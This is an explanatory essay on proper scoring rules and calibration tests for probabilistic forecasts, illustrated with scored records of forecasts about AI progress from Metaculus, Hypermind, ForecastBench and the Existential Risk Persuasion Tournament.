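If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 80% loses an extra 0.041 bits per question on average, and one who says 60% loses an extra 0.031. Both errors add 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Machete proves that on any yes/no question where the true chance isn't 50%, the log score favours the less confident of two forecasts that miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions. It can even favour a forecast that is further from the truth. In this example, 60% scores better on average than 79%.

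People who prefer the Brier score think that a score should have no such leaning. The usual reply is that every score treats some pairs of errors as equal, and the Brier score does this for errors of the same number of percentage points. Such errors can differ greatly in practical importance, as the example of the rare AI accident showed. The log score also doesn't reward vagueness for its own sake. When both forecasters are too cautious, it gives the better score to the one closer to the truth, so 65% beats 60%.

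Machete advises choosing a score by asking which error would do more harm. If forecasters understate the chance of a drought, water companies may be careless with supplies, so Machete recommends the log score there. If they overstate the chance of extreme inflation, shoppers may rush to buy before prices rise, so Machete recommends the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities. The spherical score gives a better score to the more confident of two forecasts with equal errors. The Brier score suits someone with no reason to fear one kind of error more than the other.

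On questions with more than two answers, the Brier score can favor a forecaster who gave the right answer less probability. Suppose a question asks which of three laboratories will have the best model at the end of the year, and the answer turns out to be the first. Ana had given the laboratories 50%, 50% and 0%, and Ben had given them 48%, 26% and 26%. Ana gave the right answer more probability, but Ben gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.41 to her 0.50, in the version that adds up all the categories. Bickel notes that students graded this way would probably find it unfair.

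How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the questions. Bickel compared the two scores on a Stanford midterm exam. Over five years, 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.991 for the whole exam, so the two rankings were nearly identical. In an older experiment, Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein asked 72 people to forecast stock prices, with five possible answers. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.94 in single sessions, and only 0.86 when he averaged the scores over ten sessions. Questions about the future of AI are probably more like the stock price questions than the exam questions.

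### Near misses

Suppose an event happens in 2026. One forecaster had put 10% on 2026 and 45% each on 2025 and 2027. Another had put 10% on 2026 and 90% on 2040. Both have a log loss of 3.32 bits, because both gave 10% to the right year, but the first forecast would have been much more useful to anyone planning for the event.

The CRPS separates them clearly. Counted in whole years, it adds up the Brier scores for whether the event happens by each deadline.

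| Deadline (end of year) | Had it happened? | First forecaster | Squared error | Second forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No | 45% | 0.2025 | 0% | 0 |
| 2026 | Yes | 55% | 0.2025 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2027 to 2039 (13 deadlines) | Yes | 100% | 0 | 10% | 0.81 each |
| Total, in years | | | 0.405 | | 11.34 |

The lower score is better, so the first forecaster wins by a factor of 28.

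Applying the log score to each deadline and adding up the losses gives the same ordering. Over the 15 deadlines from 2025 to 2039, the first forecaster loses 1.7 bits in total and the second loses 46.5. So the credit for near misses comes from adding up over deadlines and doesn't require squaring the errors. But the total is no longer the log loss of a record, since an event that has happened by 2026 has also happened by 2027. A forecaster who was certain and wrong about one deadline would again lose infinitely many bits.

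Until its 2018/19 season, FluSight credited near misses in a simpler way, with a "multibin" log score. This score is the logarithm of the total probability a forecast gave to values close to the actual result. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* gives the usual tolerances as one week for questions about timing and half a percentage point for questions about how much flu-like illness there was.

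Unlike the CRPS, the multibin score rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 25% chance of happening in 2025, 50% in 2026 and 25% in 2027, and the organisers count probability within one year of the outcome. The honest forecast is credited with a probability of 100% if the event happens in 2026 but only 75% if it happens in either of the other two years, so its expected loss is 0.21 bits. A forecast that puts 100% on 2026 is credited with 100% in all three years, so its expected loss is zero. FluSight returned to the ordinary log score, still cut off at −10, from the 2019/20 season.

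Wheatcroft thinks that credit for near misses is a mistake in principle. The argument is about the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for a few ordered outcomes, which had become popular for football forecasts. Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton had defended it in 2012 because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. In one of their examples, the home team wins after one forecast gave 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and a second gave 60%, 20% and 20%. The first forecast gets the better ranked probability score (0.195 against 0.200, lower being better), even though the second gave a home win more probability.

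Wheatcroft replies that nobody can tell from one match which forecast was better, because that depends on the true chances. We learn almost nothing from a home win about how likely a draw had been, so we have no basis for rewarding the probability a forecaster put on a draw. If a home win had been certain, the ranked probability score would still have favoured the first forecast, partly because that forecast gave 33% to a draw, which couldn't have happened.

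To test the scores on more realistic matches, Wheatcroft turned bookmakers' odds from 39,343 past matches into probabilities. Each trial drew a random result from one set of probabilities, which served as the truth, and used a similar set from another match as the flawed forecast. The log score identified the true probabilities more often than the other scores did, and its advantage was clearest when the two forecasts were close together. In those cases, the Brier score came second and the ranked probability score last.

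This is roughly what we would expect from statistical theory. A difference in log loss is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, and when one of two candidates is exactly right, choosing the one that gave the results a higher probability is about the best anyone can do. But no AI forecaster has exactly the right probabilities. Wheatcroft leaves open which flawed forecasts each score favours, and that is the issue in the example of 2027 and 2040, where both forecasts were poor but one was much more useful than the other.

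### Metaculus's AI questions in 2023

In 2023 three Metaculus staff, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, used the Brier score and the CRPS to grade the site's record on AI. They were responding to a claim that its yes/no forecasts about AI were "near chance", which was based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a subset of questions. They scored all the resolved questions in the site's AI categories, which covered funding, laws, export bans and hardware as well as what AI systems could do. There were 64 yes/no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 questions about a number or date, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users.

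The site combined its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction was a median that took account of when people made their forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to users with good records and then "extremised" the result, moving it further from the middle to correct for human biases.

| Lower is better | Brier score (64 yes/no questions) | CRPS (88 numbers and dates) |
|---|---|---|
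| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline was 50% for yes/no questions and an even spread over the possible answers for the others. The staff rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS the average Brier score over all thresholds. They averaged each score over the time a question was open.

Both predictions beat both baselines. Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on numbers and dates than on yes/no questions, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference, because many thresholds are easy and even the baseline scored 0.172 on number and date questions. Measured against the baselines, the Community Prediction was 17% better on yes/no questions and 44% better on numbers and dates. The 44% figure also depends on the ranges the question writers chose, since a forecast spread evenly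 over a very wide range is easy to beat.

To judge the Brier score of 0.207, the staff asked what a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% or 70% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and on questions with probabilities between those two, even a forecaster with the right probabilities will score worse than that on average. In a resampling test, the staff treated the average Community Prediction on each question as its true probability, drew random outcomes for all 64 questions, computed the Brier score, and repeated this many times. The score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs.

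The crowd's score was therefore consistent with good forecasts on hard questions. But with only 64 questions, a moderately miscalibrated crowd could easily pass a test like this, which also assumes that the outcomes were independent. Nor does the test show whether the crowd did better than a coin flip. For the questions about numbers and dates, the staff did compare the crowd with a baseline. They resampled the questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that bad luck would have lowered the Community Prediction's score to that of an even spread.

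A commenter under the post compared the Community Prediction with the Metaculus Prediction on numbers and dates. The Community Prediction led on both measures, by about 7% on the CRPS and by 0.969 to 0.842 on the log score, where higher is better on Metaculus. The commenter at first took the lower log score to be better and put the Community Prediction 13% behind, but then corrected the remark.

The lead was larger on the log score because, a Metaculus researcher explained, the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and extremising made its forecasts more overconfident. The CRPS as computed here can't exceed 1, so a forecast that is already far off can't score much worse. For example, suppose two curves put nearly all their probability half the range away from the outcome, and their densities at the outcome are 0.1 and 0.02. Both have a CRPS of roughly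 0.5, but the second has a log loss 2.3 bits higher. The Metaculus Prediction had the better Brier score on yes/no questions, so the combined method did well there, whatever harm extremising did on numbers and dates.

The researcher found the theory behind the log score more appealing but suspected that in practice it adds noise on questions about numbers and dates. That seems to conflict with Wheatcroft's simulations, in which the log score was the fastest way to identify the better forecaster. Both could be right, because the simulated forecasters stated exact probabilities for three outcomes, while people on a forecasting site draw rough curves. The log score depends on the curve's height at the exact point where the answer falls, and in a rough curve that height is partly accidental.

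### The Brier Index

Bounded scores can be hard to read too. Few people know whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good, or whether 0.103 is much worse. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, introduced a rescaled version for ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems forecast world events. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

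Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

Perfect foresight gets 100%, saying 50% every time gets 50%, and being certain and wrong every time gets 0%. When the index came out, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) had 70.6%, and the best AI systems had 67.9%. Someone who gave the actual outcome a probability of 70.6% on every question would score 70.6%. The index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right, since someone who put 51% on the correct side of every question would score only 51%.

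Kučinskas and colleagues state that the index is strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader correctly questioned this in a comment. On a single question, the index equals the probability given to the actual outcome, and scoring forecasts this way rewards exaggeration.

The problem shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, because luck then has little effect on the average whose square root is taken. A forecaster who believes 70% on each of 100 independent questions maximizes the expected index by reporting about 70.2%. On a benchmark with hundreds of questions, the incentive to misreport is negligible, but the index would be a bad way to score a single bet.

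Changing the scale also changes how trends look. Kučinskas and colleagues drew a straight line through the best AI results so far, and it reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027 on the Brier score and in May 2027 on the Brier Index. In July 2026, before either date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, whose forecasts dated from 2024.

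The published index is also hard to compare between dates. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's to allow for difficulty, then adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions before taking the square root. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' index on these questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted Brier score had changed. The average difficulty had risen by more than a third. Their lead over a forecaster who copied the market price on the day forecasts were due also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3.

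## Surprise at one outcome and calibration over many

Log loss, the Brier score and the CRPS each grade one forecast at a time. Some people would rather judge forecasters by their calibration over many forecasts, because events given an honest 5% chance will sometimes happen. Their favourite example is the weather forecaster. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2012) names calibration as one reason the election forecaster Nate Silver treated meteorologists as heroes in *The Signal and the Noise*.

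Calibration matters to people who act on forecasts. Suppose you take an umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain is above 30%. If the forecasts are calibrated, finding out later how often it rained on the 20% days and the 40% days won't make you wish you had used a different rule. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves a general version of this for every decision with bounded payoffs. The proof excludes the log score because the score's penalties have no upper limit.

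Greenberg helped build an app that trains people's calibration. Users answer thousands of practice questions on subjects such as trivia and simple maths, and the app plots how often they were right at each level of confidence. Few people have made nearly that many forecasts about AI.

### What a surprise proves

An event given a 5% chance has a surprisal of 4.32 bits if it happens. But if the probabilities are right, someone who gives 5% to each of 20 independent events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one happen. Out of 100 such events, about five should happen. If none did, that would also count against the forecaster, since the chance of that is only 0.6%.

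The useful comparison is between how surprised a forecaster was and how surprised they should have expected to be. A forecaster's own probabilities imply an expected log loss, which is the entropy of those probabilities. If the actual log loss exceeds this by more than luck can explain, the forecaster was overconfident. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022) call this the entropy test in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*.

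Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events a 90% chance each. Each forecast has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the forecaster should expect a total penalty of 4.69 bits.

| Events that failed to happen | Total log loss (bits) | Chance if the forecaster is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 35% |
| 1 | 4.69 | 39% |
| 2 | 7.86 | 19% |
| 3 or more | at least 11.03 | 7% |

If a forecaster assigns 90% to each of ten independent events and two don't happen, the total log loss is 7.86 bits, well above the expected 4.69. But a calibrated forecaster would have two or more misses 26% of the time, so this record is very weak evidence of overconfidence.

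For longer records, *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* (2019) gives a standardised version:

z = (total log loss − total entropy) / √(total variance).

The variance of the log loss for a yes/no forecast of q is q(1 − q)[log₂(q/(1 − q))]², which is 0.904 at 90%. Two misses in ten forecasts at 90% put the total loss 3.17 bits above expectation, and the standard deviation is 3.01 bits, so z = 1.05. At the same miss rate over 100 forecasts, z rises to 3.3. A calibrated forecaster would miss 20 or more in about one of every 500 such records. These figures assume independent questions. If questions are linked, one mistake can produce a run of misses.

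Knüppel and colleagues illustrate the test with 1,000 simulated outcomes, each a pair of linked quantities whose true variance is twice the forecast variance. In theory, the log loss should exceed the forecast's entropy by 1 nat (1.44 bits) per outcome on average, and the gap in their simulation is clearly positive.

A negative gap suggests underconfidence. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) studies seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, an air pressure pattern. Earlier researchers had concluded that these forecasts predicted the real weather better than they predicted their own simulations. Bröcker and Bach built a related measure from the score that forecasts would get if they were right about their own uncertainty, and found the evidence for that conclusion less clear.

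The entropy test has blind spots, which are easy to see when the gap is written out for a single yes/no question. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

log loss − entropy = (y − q) × log₂((1 − q)/q).

The logarithm is zero at q = 50%, so a forecaster who always says 50% can't fail the test, even if every event happens. The logarithm is also much larger for extreme forecasts, so an error in the frequency of 99% events counts 11 times as much as the same error for 60% events.

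In 1986 David Spiegelhalter proposed a similar test based on the Brier score. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2011) describes the test, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives its formula. It weights each error by 1 − 2q instead of a logarithm. This weight is also zero at 50%, but an error at 99% counts only about five times as much as one at 60%. When every forecast has the same probability, as in the example with ten events, the two tests give the same z.

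Opposite errors can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster says 90% about 100 events, of which 80 happen, and 70% about another 100, of which 96 happen. Compared with the loss expected if the forecaster's probabilities were right, the log loss is 31.7 bits too high on the first group and 31.8 bits too low on the second. The total is therefore almost exactly as expected, and the forecaster passes, even though the events given 70% happened more often than those given 90%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports opposite errors in the pooled forecasts for 2025, which were too low on revenue and too high on public attention.

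### Splitting the average log loss

We can group forecasts by stated probability to find out where a forecaster's losses come from. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the forecasts, all with stated probability qₖ, and let fₖ be the frequency with which its events happened. Let f̄ be the base rate, which is the frequency over all groups, and let H(f) be the entropy of a yes/no event with probability f.

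The average log loss within a group is a cross-entropy, so it equals

H(fₖ) + D(fₖ‖qₖ).

Someone who said f̄ on every question would have an average log loss of H(fₖ) + D(fₖ‖f̄) in the same group, and H(f̄) overall. Averaging over the groups gives

H(f̄) = Σ wₖH(fₖ) + Σ wₖD(fₖ‖f̄).

Using this to replace Σ wₖH(fₖ) in the forecaster's own average gives

average log loss = H(f̄) − Σ wₖD(fₖ‖f̄) + Σ wₖD(fₖ‖qₖ).

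The terms on the right are the uncertainty in the base rate, the discrimination and the miscalibration. Discrimination lowers the loss and is large when events happen much more often in some groups than in others. Meteorologists call it "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question.

Allan Murphy published this split for the Brier score in 1973. For that score, uncertainty is f̄(1 − f̄), discrimination is the average of (fₖ − f̄)², and miscalibration is the average of (qₖ − fₖ)². In 1982, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg derived the split for every strictly proper scoring rule on yes/no questions. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives it for any finite number of possible answers and writes that the 1982 result seemed little known among atmospheric scientists.

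Suppose half the questions in a large set about AI have a 10% chance of resolving yes and the other half have a 50% chance, so that 30% resolve yes overall. One forecaster says 30% every time. Another can tell the halves apart and gives the right probabilities. A third can also tell them apart but exaggerates the difference, saying 2% and 60%.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Average log loss (bits) | Brier score |
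|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on everything | 0.881 | 0 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.210 |
| 10% and 50% | 0.881 | 0.147 | 0 | 0.734 | 0.170 |
| 2% and 60% | 0.881 | 0.147 | 0.076 | 0.810 | 0.178 |

The forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, so a comparison based only on calibration would favor that forecaster over the one who says 2% and 60%. Both scores rank the second forecaster higher, because the exaggerated forecasts still contain useful information about which events are more likely.

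Under the log score, the penalty for exaggeration can outweigh the benefit of that information. If the third forecaster said 0.5% instead of 2%, the average log loss would be 0.900 bits, worse than saying 30% every time. The exaggerated forecasts would still get a better Brier score than saying 30% every time, even if the forecaster said zero instead of 0.5%.

Miscalibration is also easier to repair. Someone with a long enough record of the third forecaster's predictions and their outcomes could read every "2%" as 10% and every "60%" as 50%, which would lower the log loss to 0.734 bits. No such relabelling would help the forecaster who always says 30%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that the best relabelling removes the miscalibration and leaves the rest of the expected loss unchanged.

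The relabelling can be done as the outcomes come in. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster stated the same probability. They prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as the miscalibration, even if the forecaster's habits change. They also give a version for the log score. The method works only if the forecaster repeats the same probabilities often enough to build up a record, since after three forecasts of 60% the correction would be mostly noise.

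### Diagrams and percentiles

A reliability diagram shows where a forecaster is miscalibrated. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes the usual method, which is to sort the forecasts into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plot how often the events in each bin happened. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal, while an overconfident forecaster's points lie above it on the left and below it on the right. The forecaster who said 2% and 60% would have one point at a height of 10% and another at 50%.

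A calibration plot is noisy when each bin holds few forecasts. If a bin holds ten independent forecasts of 70%, a calibrated forecaster's observed frequency has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so it could easily be 50% or 90%. With 100 such forecasts, the standard deviation falls to under 5 points.

The choice of bins matters too. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) compares diagrams of the same rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, drawn with 9, 10 and 11 bins. It proposes a method that uses the data to set the groups. The method sorts the forecasts by stated probability, then merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher forecasts has the lower observed frequency. For example, if someone forecasts 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the second, fourth and fifth events happen, the 30% and 50% forecasts merge into a group with a frequency of one half, because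 the 30% event happened and the 50% event didn't. The merging then stops, because the frequencies no longer fall at any point as the forecasts rise. Bands on the diagram show how far the curve could depart from the diagonal by chance.

Splitting the Brier score into calibration and discrimination is useless unless forecasts are grouped. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that if no two forecasts are the same, every forecast is its own group, and the frequency in each group is either 0 or 1. The split then shows perfect discrimination and attributes the whole score to miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster says 78%, 79%, 81% and 82%, and three of the four events happen. The average forecast of 80% is close to the observed 75%, but all four forecasts look miscalibrated if each is treated as its own group. Two analysts could therefore disagree about the calibration of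 a small set of AI forecasts just because they grouped them differently, although they would agree on the average log loss.

For forecasts of numbers and dates, the usual way to check calibration is to find each outcome's percentile, which is the probability the forecaster gave to that result or less. If a forecaster put 92% on a benchmark result of 71% or below, and the result is 71%, its percentile is 92. Over many calibrated forecasts, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they pile up at both ends, the forecaster's curves were too narrow, and if they crowd into the middle, the curves were too wide. If most are high, the forecaster tended to expect lower results than the ones that occurred.

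*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) shows how much expected log score a forecaster could gain by correcting forecasts whose outcomes fall at uneven percentiles. The gain is the KL divergence of the percentiles' actual distribution from an even spread. In the Farnam Street interview *Nate Silver Confidence Kills Predictions*, Silver said that ranges meant to cover 90% of outcomes usually cover only 50%. If the percentiles are otherwise evenly spread inside and outside the range, that mistake lowers the expected log score by 0.74 bits per question.

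Evenly spread percentiles don't guarantee good calibration, however. Knüppel and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which shifting or stretching calibrated forecasts can't improve them. Suppose a forecaster's curves are too low on benchmark questions, where the percentiles spread evenly from 50 to 100, and too high on robotics questions, where they spread evenly from 0 to 50. With equal numbers of both, the combined percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, but plotting the subjects separately would reveal the problem.

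### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Hart give an example of two forecasters who are both calibrated but differ in how well they predict. It rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while the other says 50% every day. The first has a log loss of zero, and the second loses 1 bit a day. Someone who said 75% before the rainy days and 25% before the dry ones would be badly calibrated, yet would lose only 0.42 bits a day. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

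In that example, the forecaster who says 50% at least knows how often it rains. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. The paper treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can keep the forecaster miscalibrated by making the event happen whenever the rule gives it less than 50% and preventing it otherwise. But a forecaster who may choose partly at random has a method that brings the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the opponent does.

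One way to do this is to keep a record for each of the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on. Suppose events given 35% have so far happened too often, and events given 45% not often enough. The forecaster picks one of those two numbers at random. If the event happens, a pick of 45% improves that record, while a pick of 35% worsens that one. If it doesn't happen, 35% improves and 45% worsens. With suitable odds of picking each number, the improvements and setbacks roughly balance on average, so the errors become small compared with the growing number of forecasts. A neighbouring pair like this always exists when no record is already close enough, because the observed frequency can't be far below 5% or far above 95%.

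This is a serious objection to using calibration as proof of expertise, but few people who forecast AI progress could use the method. It requires many forecasts, and the forecaster has to learn each outcome before making the next one. Someone who answers 30 questions in one afternoon, all resolving in 2027, learns none of the outcomes before finishing.

A more practical trick is to repair a poor calibration record with easy questions. Suppose a forecaster has said 80% ten times, and only seven of those events happened. The forecaster could now say 80% about five things that are certain to happen, making the record 12 out of 15, exactly 80%. The log score gives no reason to do this, because each of those five forecasts would score 0.32 bits worse than an honest forecast of 100%.

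*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows how calibration can penalise a useful forecast. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, so events given 10% happened 20% of the time, and this forecaster looks worse calibrated. Yet the surprisal of the winner is 3.32 bits for the second forecaster and 6.64 for the first.

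The example makes calibration look a little worse than it is. Only one cardinal can win, so the front-runners' observed frequency must be either 20% or zero and can never match the stated 10%. Over many conclaves, the second forecaster could also be calibrated. But many AI questions, such as which company will have the best model, also have only one winner, and nobody will have hundreds of them to average over. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

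### Overconfidence before any outcome

Unlike the checks so far, which all needed outcomes, a survey by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini shows that a crowd can reveal its overconfidence without them. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), Carlini invited readers to answer about 30 questions. Half were yes/no questions, and the rest asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini wanted people to commit to predictions that could be proved wrong, with a stated confidence, and offered to send them yearly reminders of their answers.

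Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) looked at the spread of answers, because the questions were about 2027 and 2030 and couldn't yet be graded in February 2025. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. Many readers gave narrow ranges that didn't overlap, and Carlini found that at most half of them could be right, whatever the answer. Anyone unsure could have answered 0 to 100. Carlini reports similar overconfidence on all the questions.

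Readers can make the same check on any such survey by counting how many of the ranges contain each possible answer. The highest count is the most people who can be right. If three equal groups answer 20–40%, 50–70% and 80–95%, at most a third of the respondents can be right.

If forecasters' 90% ranges conflict so much on one question that at least half must miss, that doesn't quite prove overconfidence, since even calibrated forecasters miss one time in ten and may miss together. But if a crowd's 90% ranges are calibrated, only 10% of them miss on average across questions, so half or more can miss on at most one question in five. A crowd whose ranges conflict this badly on question after question can't be calibrated.

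The entropy test shows how large the problem is if each range is treated as a yes/no forecast, with a 90% chance that the answer falls inside. People who give such ranges expect to lose an average of 0.47 bits per question. If no more than half of the ranges for a question can contain the answer, their average loss on that question will be at least 1.74 bits, whatever the answer is.

The check applies to the crowd as a whole, so it can't identify which people were overconfident. Someone who gave a narrow range may have had good reasons for it. The check also works only when people's ranges disagree. If everyone had answered 90–92%, they could all have been right, and the ranges alone would have given no sign of a problem.

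## What scored forecasts of AI progress have shown

Carlini's questions are about 2027 and 2030, but many other forecasts of AI progress have already resolved. Most people who reviewed them found that forecasters had underestimated progress, especially on benchmarks. Few reviewers computed a log score. Some compared results with the forecasts' medians, some counted how often a result fell inside a stated range, and one team compared the pace of real progress with the pace in its own scenario.

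### Forecasts that covered every possible result

The oldest of these forecasts date from before ChatGPT. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best result on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

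The forecasters' central estimates for June 2022 were 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual results were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the upper tails of the forecasts. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast in recognising actions in videos, but slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can still recognise images altered to fool it.

These forecasts were full distributions, so anyone with the curves could compute a log loss, but Steinhardt instead reported where each result fell in the distribution. If the MATH forecast had been a bell curve centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the result would have been 4.7 standard deviations above the centre. The log loss would then have been 15.9 bits higher than if the result had been exactly 12.7%. Doubling the standard deviation to 16 points would have lowered the log loss by 11.0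 bits.

The width matters because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a curve people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, complained about the limit but still called his MATH forecast poor. He thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, who used a tool without the limit. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

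Google's Minerva model set the MATH record of 50.3%, which Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had announced it a day later, the best result on the due date would have been about 7%. For the bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the log loss would have been only 0.4 bits above its minimum, and the CRPS would have been 3.5 points instead of 33.1. Under either score, one day's delay would have made a forecast that badly underestimated AI look good.

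Steinhardt published forecasts in July 2022 and graded them a year later. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU, and Metaculus users had given similar forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters still underestimated progress. That is a lot to conclude from two benchmarks, and the evidence about researchers in the first year was mostly informal, since Steinhardt had relied on conversations with colleagues.

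A tournament that Metaculus ran for the foundation Open Philanthropy provides an average log score for a larger set of questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark results, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Their deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away.

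The Metaculus Prediction had an average log score of 0.701 when the AI questions closed. The average for all resolved questions about numbers and dates on the site was 2.17. Higher scores are better, and an even spread over a question's range scores 0. If these scores use base-2 logarithms, the forecasts typically gave the outcome 1.6 times the density of an even spread on the AI questions and 4.5 times on the site as a whole. If they use natural logarithms, the factors are 2.0 and 8.8. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat the even spread.

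The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 partly depends on how people wrote the questions. If a question writer doubles the range by adding values that nobody expects, the density of the even spread halves, and every sensible forecast gains 1 bit. The AI questions may also have been harder or attracted less careful forecasters, as Prieto suggests. An earlier group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 such questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Metaculus's analysis of 152 AI questions, from the same year as Prieto's review, also found that the site's forecasts beat simple baselines.

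Prieto checked for bias by looking at the percentile of each forecast where the outcome fell. Over all 69 questions, these percentiles were consistent with an even spread from 0 to 100, so the forecasts looked unbiased. But when Prieto separated the questions by subject, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of papers. These opposite errors had cancelled out in the pooled data. Economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

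The overestimates tended to be large. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, it would fall between them four times as often as below the 10th. These misses may not have been about AI, however. Prieto notes that one set of hardware questions was about a ranking of supercomputers used mostly for numerical simulations, and that the number of new papers over six months may depend on when conferences are held.

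Prieto found no relationship between the log score and either the time from a question's closing to its resolution or the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. People might expect forecasts to be worse when the resolution is further away and better when more people take part.

### Six bits between experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a direct comparison between specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 169 people took part from June to October 2022, forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes: the results on MATH, MMLU and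 QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts), and gold-level performance at the IMO in July 2025. Each group's log losses can be calculated from these probabilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Log loss (bits) | Experts | Log loss (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 3.43 | 21.4% | 2.22 | 1.20 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 3.80 | 25% | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 2.31 | 43.5% | 1.20 | 1.11 |
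| IMO gold | 2.3% | 5.44 | 8.6% | 3.54 | 1.90 |
| Total | | 14.98 | | 8.96 | 6.01 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

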